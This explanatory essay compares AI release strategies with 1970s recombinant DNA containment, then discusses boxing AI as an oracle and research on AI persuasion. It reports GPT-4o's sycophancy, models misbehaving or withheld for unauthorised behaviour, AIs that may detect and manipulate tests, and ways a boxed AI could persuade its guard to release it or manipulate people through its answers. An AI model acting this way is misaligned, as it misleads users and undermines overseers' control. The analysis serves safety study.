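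OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, from systems that solve toy problems to ones that change the world. In that case, developers could practise for the jump only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they deserved, which is how OpenAI now described its handling of GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

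Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the caution over GPT-2 had been justified at the time and was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the new statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2019 record supports his account of the history, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied each step before taking the next. His second charge is harder to settle, because OpenAI also says in the statement that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and suggests that it may limit riskier models to trusted users or constrained environments.

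OpenAI's argument depends on each release being a small step in several respects, not only in capability. A slightly more capable model may reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it comes out, or gain access to tools its predecessor lacked. Society also needs time between releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, but it made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The company warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

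### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

One of those updates is the best-documented example of OpenAI learning from a mistake after release. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Users reported that it praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025).

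OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as a source of scores for the model's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score that had limited flattery, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

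The tests before release had mostly looked good. The new version did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to trust the good test results over its testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

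OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days:

- **Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI released the update to users.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear to the company that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

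The company then began adding checks for flattery to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the other results looked good. It planned to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this one in advance because it had expected the effects to be minor.

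The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation rather thin, but he compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Like an air accident report, the second explanation traces the causes and describes what will change, but OpenAI was investigating itself, whereas air accident investigators are independent.

The episode supports OpenAI's claim that real use reveals what tests miss, but less strongly than it first seems to, because the company had foreseen the fault and could have tested for it before release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for it, which left the fault to be revealed in use by half a billion people.

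### Which errors allow a second attempt

OpenAI could learn from this error because it was visible, bounded and reversible. Users could see the flattery in the replies. The model's output was mostly conversation, so it could cause harm mainly through what users then believed or did. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers and still had the previous version, so it could replace the model for everyone without users having to do anything.

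Each of these had limits, even in this case. The people in the A/B test had seen the new replies too, and had liked them. Wentworth worried that training on human ratings favours the faults people habitually overlook, and a milder form of flattery might have stayed in place for a long time. The harm was bounded for society as a whole, but not necessarily for each user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the company acknowledged that this kind of behaviour could affect mental health or encourage risky acts. If someone acted on a reply that encouraged a destructive plan, restoring the old model would not undo what they had done.

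Other AI failures lack one or more of these properties. People may not notice when a model hides its aims or a skilled group quietly misuses it. Harm that builds up slowly, as with leaded petrol, may go unnoticed for years. Failures can also harm people far beyond a model's users, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker breaks into with the model's help. An agent with wide access can cause damage before anyone reads its log, and a company can't retrieve stolen data or published weights by switching a model off.

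People could still learn something from most of these failures. After a serious cyberattack, investigators can usually work out at least part of what happened, and other organisations can fix the same weakness. The victims may be unable to undo the harm, but this is not the kind of irreversible failure that concerns Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Even so, an attack can be bad enough that a company should act before it happens, and Anthropic believed it was in that situation in April 2026.

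### Claude Mythos Preview and limited release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

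Attackers could use the model to exploit such flaws and defenders could use it to repair them, so Anthropic gave it to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. It planned to develop safeguards against misuse on a less dangerous model before offering anything as powerful as Mythos to everyone.

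Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It warned that many other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The restriction could therefore only give people time to repair the flaws, and its value depended on how quickly they did so. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part of the work.

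Some people doubted that Mythos was dangerous enough to justify limiting its release. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the claims seemed overhyped and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. This is a weakness of limited release, because the company withholding the model also controls much of the evidence for its decision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

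The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and separated two abilities that people had often confused. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring how well a model exploits flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

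The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited open-source software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered. It concluded that the model family's abilities were not just hype, and that if access became wide, people would probably have to fix software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

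The review supports Anthropic's caution more than it supports the company's most dramatic claims. The case for restricting the model rested mainly on its ability to exploit flaws, where the evidence was strongest. Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the general public without a catastrophe, but by Epoch AI's measure it was considerably weaker at exploiting flaws than the restricted model.

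Limited release keeps part of what OpenAI values in gradual release, because real users try the model on real problems and report what they find. But these users are less varied than the general public. A few hundred organisations looking for software flaws, for example, would be unlikely to notice that a model encouraged people's delusions. Restricting access also makes misuse by the public less likely, but it does little to contain a model that itself misbehaves inside a partner's network.

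Anthropic soon widened access. On 2 June it said that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release at this level and knew of no other developer that had them. By 12 June it had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards, but it had to withdraw the model that day. The US government, apparently concerned that someone had found a way around the safeguards, had barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling both for everyone. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that Fable 5 returned after 18 days with one more safety filter. The episode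 showed that a company can withdraw even a very widely used model at short notice, provided it hasn't released the weights.

### How OpenAI's policy changed in 2026

OpenAI also began to restrict who got its models first. In June, at the Trump administration's request, it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve customers one by one.

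OpenAI reaffirmed iterative deployment the following month in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some of its own staff access to a model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately, and restored limited access. It argued that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so developers must also start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop.

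This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but the "deployment" was only internal. In 2023 OpenAI mainly recommended learning from models it released to the public. By July 2026 it was also describing a trial inside the company as iterative deployment, which brings its policy closer to the case for containment. The change also makes METR's warning about internal use more pressing, because the first trial of a dangerous model may now take place on the developer's own network.

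In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model with this rating can, given suitable tools and access, discover previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely by itself. The company delayed the release for more safety tests and offered the model to selected organisations first, but ordinary subscribers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whereas Anthropic had kept the whole of Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI restricted only Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers and released the rest, relying on stronger safeguards.

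Later that month, a week after pausing training of its most advanced models, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI acted on its own researchers' concerns before release, whereas with GPT-4o it had overridden its testers' doubts and corrected the model afterwards.

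*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's most recent account of its approach, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI still uses gradual release, and its decision to sell a model rated Critical suggests that it still expects to manage serious risks while people use the product. But it now puts containment first, and a model must pass through two stages inside the company before OpenAI can learn anything from the public's use of it.

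## Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s: containment agreed before any harm

In the 1970s biologists agreed to contain recombinant DNA, a new technology for joining genetic material from different organisms, before it had injured anyone. A biologist cuts DNA from two sources with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that pieces from one can join to pieces from the other. One of the pieces is a vector, usually a virus or a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, which carries the foreign gene into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene along with its own DNA. According to the US National Institutes of Health's draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), researchers had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

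### The voluntary halt of 1974

*E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory strain carrying a foreign gene escaped, the gene might spread among people, animals or plants, and nobody could retrieve it. Researchers at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and the Academy formed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg.

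In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. One type would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to start a programme of experiments on the hazards and called for an international meeting. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen as a result.

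Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* found no comparable self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The committee asked for little, which probably helped. The halt covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months. Some of the people who requested it had helped to invent the technique, so they were delaying their own work.

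### Matching the barrier to the risk

About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with containment as strong as the estimated risk required. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four grades, each of which adds to the precautions of the one before:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions added |
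|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from most cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from primates into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria and vectors |
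| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

The participants ruled out a few experiments even at the highest level of containment, including copying genes for toxins and using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The participants graded the experiments largely by how much they didn't know. DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so random fragments of it required a moderate-risk laboratory. Once a researcher had fully characterised a fragment and found it harmless, work on it could move to a low-risk laboratory. The participants called all the grades provisional. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start, and thought many of the hazards might turn out to be less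 serious or less likely than they feared.

The scientists expected the largest gain in safety to come from the bacteria. A laboratory's walls and filters can fail if someone spills a sample or ignores the rules. Biological containment still works after such an accident, because the bacterium can't survive outside the laboratory and the vector carrying the foreign DNA can't easily move to another host. The geneticist Roy Curtiss built the best-known strain, χ1776, by combining several genetic defects in *E. coli*. One defect left it unable to make an essential component of its cell wall, so it needed an ingredient that was available in the laboratory but not in the human gut. Bile salts in the gut also killed it.

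The participants insisted that anyone relying on such a strain first test it rigorously. NIH later required that fewer than one in 100 million cells pass on the foreign DNA under specified test conditions, whether by surviving or by transferring it to other organisms. Even under this strict limit, a larger culture could contain more cells that pass on the DNA. At a billion cells per millilitre, ten millilitres of culture contain ten billion cells, of which up to 100 could pass it on. Ten litres could contain up to 100,000 such cells. The Asilomar participants therefore thought large-scale work needed stronger containment, and they put off experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful.

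### The 1976 guidelines

On 23 June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines assigned levels of physical and biological containment to each permitted type of experiment and prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

NIH was frank about how little evidence it had. In its environmental impact statement, it wrote that confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on the judgement of scientists, who believed that a harmful organism was very unlikely to escape and that the effects would be minor or nil if one did. It conceded that the scientists might turn out to be wrong. US law normally required NIH to finish its environmental review before issuing the guidelines, but it issued them first because it thought an escape was more likely without them.

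The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to researchers it funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). But the guidelines never became law, and private companies that took no federal money could ignore them.

### Why the rules became looser

Researchers then tested the hazards directly, as Berg's committee had asked. In a maximum-containment laboratory at NIH, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The team reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Because the experiment had deliberately given the bacteria a chance to cause the feared harm, this was stronger evidence of safety than the absence of accidents, which might have meant only that the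 barriers were working.

NIH revised the rules in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service, it broadened the membership of its advisory committee in December 1978, and in January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain researchers used in about 80% of studies. By 1994, NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* exempted many experiments with that strain. In 1983 Bernard Talbot, a senior NIH official who wrote a history of the guidelines, still described the risks of the research as hypothetical.

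### What the caution cost

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said publicly that the alarm had been a mistake. If the danger was never real, the precautions needlessly delayed useful research. Sixteen months passed between Asilomar and the guidelines, and the stricter laboratories were expensive and rare. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to take its work to a military laboratory in England to meet the required standard.

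This objection looks stronger now than it would have in 1975, before experiments had shown that the risk was small. It applies more strongly to the pace at which NIH relaxed the rules afterwards. The Asilomar participants had promised to adjust the rules as they learned more, and each year that NIH kept a rule it no longer needed, it restricted research unnecessarily. Still, NIH did loosen the rules within a few years, a better result than one would expect from Wildavsky's account of precaution.

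Other critics objected that scientists were regulating themselves. NIH counted 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers among those at Asilomar, but most of the people judging the research's risks hoped to do the research themselves. NIH had a similar conflict of interest, since it both funded the research and wrote the rules. The participants also defined the problem narrowly, and their statement covers accidents but not deliberate misuse. But few people outside the field could have judged the hazards in 1974, and those who could raise the alarm did so somewhat against their own interests.

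As a precedent for AI, the episode shows that researchers can pause, agree on barriers and relax them as evidence arrives. But because the danger was small, it provides little evidence that the barriers would have held against a dangerous organism.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic adapted this kind of grading to AI in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for itself. Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's grades for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Those grades resemble the four agreed at Asilomar. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model reached ASL-3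 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

Each level had measures for using a model and separate "containment measures" for possessing one. The containment measures for ASL-3 were mostly meant to make the weights hard for outsiders to steal, whereas containment in a biological laboratory mainly keeps organisms from getting out. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever a model's abilities were about to exceed what the containment measures in place could handle.

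Anthropic saw from the start that comparing its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to biosafety levels had one weakness. The highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it" and left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define it before training an ASL-3 model. In this respect AI developers are closer to the scientists at Asilomar, who also had to grade things that did not yet exist. But those scientists could base their estimates on where the DNA came from, and AI developers have no equally good guide to what a new model will be able to do. Anthropic compared the problem to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a dangerous ability, such as firing a rocket boost.

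### What remains of the levels in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called this the most significant update yet. According to Anthropic's policy page, version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL names for protections the company already uses. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, first activated in May 2025, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and security for the model weights. But it no longer plans to list controls for each higher level, because it found that approach too rigid. For future models, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for instance that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more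 likely.

Anthropic's promise to pause is now conditional. It commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that all of them can make a convincing case that they have contained catastrophic risks. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for the change, both problems that the biologists of the 1970s largely avoided. The first was that its measurements were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were so slow that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second reason was competition, as Anthropic feared that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections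 would set the pace. In 1974 every laboratory observed the halt, and from 1976 NIH could make containment a condition of its grants. No single funder has that power over AI companies, though governments have begun to require large developers to publish frameworks like Anthropic's.

### Bacteria do not look for a way out

A bacterium escapes by accident, in a spill or on someone's hands. Among billions of cells, a mutant may have lost one of the defects meant to stop it surviving outside the lab, which is a good reason to give a strain several such defects. Mutations are random, whereas an AI agent that fails to get past a barrier can work out why and try something else.

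If one experiment in a thousand leads to a spill, and one spill in a thousand contains bacteria that can survive, the combined risk is one in a million, provided the two failures are independent. A capable AI system may get past several barriers with the same skill, so its developers can't simply multiply the probabilities to work out how much safety each extra barrier adds.

Biologists can also test how well bacteria would survive an escape by putting a counted number into conditions like those outside the laboratory and later counting the survivors. The bacteria will not behave differently because they are being tested, but Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. If it does, a low rate of escape attempts in a laboratory would be much weaker evidence of safety than a low survival rate among bacteria.

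The weakened organism is the hardest part of the 1970s design to apply to AI. *E. coli* can copy DNA without being able to survive in the human gut, so biologists could remove the dangerous property and keep the useful one. In AI, the same property is often both useful and dangerous. For example, the skill that made Claude Mythos Preview useful to defenders also made it dangerous. Training a model to refuse harmful requests or taking away its tools and connections leaves the ability in place.

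## The sealed machine that only answers questions

Taking away an AI system's tools at least limits what it can do with its abilities. The most thorough way to do this is to seal the system off except for one channel, through which people send questions and it returns answers. Researchers call such a system an oracle. It could not run commands, move money or contact strangers, so it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers.

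Much of what people want from a very capable AI is information, such as a proof or a drug design, and an oracle could still provide that while sealed. But the arrangement depends heavily on the human guard, who talks to the system and decides whether to let it out. The debate is mostly about whether the guard can keep refusing to release it, and how much of its answers they can safely read.

### Why a perfect seal would be pointless

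In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest version, in which developers create AI inside a leakproof simulated world and watch how it behaves before deciding whether to give it access to the real world. He concluded that a truly leakproof system was impossible, or at least pointless. Even watching the system lets out information that affects what developers do next, and they gain nothing by building a system they can't learn from.

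The developers can also open the barrier, and what they learn from the system might lead them to let it out. A system that knew about them could describe the diseases it would cure if released and the people who would die while the developers hesitated. Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human intelligence could work out which messages would get it released. It might not need a conversation if it had read enough human writing and people were watching what it did. Developers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, so they could not talk with the system, give it human texts, or leave any quirk in its simulated world that hints at a designer.

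Today's developers abandoned that condition from the start by training language models on enormous amounts of human writing. An oracle could not meet it anyway, since every question reveals something about the person asking.

Chalmers still thought isolation was worth trying. He believed that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that people might be able to confine earlier systems long enough to study them. If those systems proved trustworthy, developers could gradually relax the restrictions, beginning with limited communication. Otherwise, they could keep the systems isolated or slow the simulation down. He was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because that might amount to genocide if the systems were conscious.

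His argument against the perfect seal is hard to dispute, but his prediction about superintelligence is less certain because it assumes that some message would persuade the guard and that the channel can carry it. Nobody knows how to rule out such a message, but developers can limit how much the channel carries.

### An oracle's motives

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, AI systems that act in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even a perfectly behaved oracle would pose some danger, because its owner could use good answers for bad purposes and some true answers are dangerous in themselves.

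The oracle might also have an incentive to influence people. Suppose its training rewarded accurate forecasts, and a regulator asks it how much money customers will withdraw from a bank next week. If it predicts a bank run and the prediction becomes public, frightened customers may make it come true. The oracle would then have caused a bank run to improve its score, while remaining sealed and saying nothing false.

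According to *Oracle paper*, a short summary of later work on the problem, most designs give an oracle a motive to manipulate people through its answers. That work proposes two designs that avoid this. In the first, the oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. Developers could train it to do so by locking away a random selection of its answers until events show whether they were right, and rewarding it only for those. Because nobody reads those answers beforehand, the oracle can't earn a reward by, for example, predicting a bank run that its prediction causes. The second design limits how much information each answer can carry.

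The unread-answer design works only for questions whose answers people can check later without having used them, so it suits forecasts better than inventions. It also removes only the motive that comes from the reward. An oracle that had picked up some other aim in training could still pursue it through the answers people do read, so the design relies partly on alignment.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky also objected that people with an oracle would have to manage the consequences of using powers that no human could have invented, whereas an aligned AI acting in the world would manage the consequences of its actions itself. He asked whether the oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and warn people of anything they would care about. An oracle that reliably did so would already be largely aligned. Without these warnings, people could end up like the user in Wentworth's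 fusion generator example, who didn't know what to ask.

### Two hours with a human guard

In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing people who told him that no AI could talk them into letting it out, because they could always say no. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while the other person played the guard, or "Gatekeeper". They would talk for at least two hours, and if the guard had not let him out by then, he would pay the guard. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

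For the 2002 games the players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had kept to the restrictions on the AI player in both games:

- The guard must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
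- The guard must choose to let the AI out. Tricking the guard into typing the words doesn't count, and nor does persuading them to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could use to escape.
- The AI player decides the results of any test the guard carries out in the story. If the guard asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
- Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

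Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they are weak evidence. He defended keeping the conversations secret by saying that people who read a transcript would simply insist that they would not have been convinced. That may well be true, but the secrecy means nobody else can tell whether the guards gave in to a good argument, to emotional pressure or to curiosity. The guards also risked no more than a small payment and some embarrassment, and might have been far more stubborn with a real AI. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, called the games unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible.

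The rules also leave out precautions that a sensible laboratory would take. A guard may not consult real colleagues or have the AI argue with a simulated committee. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which several guards had to agree, or in which the guard could open the box but had no authority to. He left these for others to try. In other respects, the games were harder for the AI player than reality would be for a powerful AI. The player had only human intelligence and a few hours, and giving the guard a gift with hidden dangers did not count as a win.

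Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one guard's defeat. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports a win in each role. Some guards say winning is easy but dull, because they can repeat the same refusal for two hours. Nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate from these reports, since players choose whether to take part and whether to publish the result.

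The games are evidence against the claim that prompted them, because some players were certain that no conversation could change their minds and then changed them within hours. But a few such cases are weak evidence about how often a trained guard would fail, and no evidence about how persuasive an AI would be.

### AI against champion debaters

Much better evidence on that point comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

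In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the position again. Software randomly assigned them an AI or human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

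The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They offered most groups prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
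| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI that beat them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Before the coaching, they had trailed the AI by 6.0 points, measured within a single experiment. None of the 275 individual persuaders did better than the AI's average. Of the people who had opposed a position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

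The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

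In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as their stated opinions, at least when the stakes were small.

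Letting out a dangerous AI is a much bigger step than giving away part of a bonus. The people in the study were paid volunteers discussing ordinary politics, and nobody had warned them that their partner might try to manipulate them. A guard would have instructions to refuse and might also need colleagues to agree. But a guard might talk to the system every day for months, and later systems may be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

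When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about politics, where people have time to think again, but a guard needs to be persuaded only once if opening the box is irreversible.

### How many bits to let out

Developers can protect the guard by limiting how much information the oracle's answers carry, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among *n* equally likely answers carries log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so picking one of eight options takes three. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character, since much of it is predictable, so a 500-word page of about 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits. An oracle that writes a page is therefore choosing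 among about 2<sup>3000</sup> possible pages, a number with more than 900 digits, and the guard sees only one of them.

Yampolskiy proposed asking the AI only "safe questions". People must be able to find the answer without the AI, the possible answers must be equally likely as far as they know, and the reply must fit into a single bit. In his example, a scientist has two potential cancer treatments that would each take three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first.

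If exactly one treatment works, an honest answer saves an average of a year and a half compared with tossing a coin, because the coin would pick the wrong treatment half the time and waste three years. A hostile AI that knew the truth could add the same average delay by naming the wrong treatment. Even then, the scientist would be no worse off than after an unlucky guess, because people devised both treatments and were willing to test either. The scientist would lose that protection if the oracle wrote a page describing a treatment of its own.

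Few important questions meet these conditions, and each useful answer would tempt people to relax them. Limiting the information in each answer also achieves little without a limit on the total. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, and 3,000 can convey as much as a page of text.

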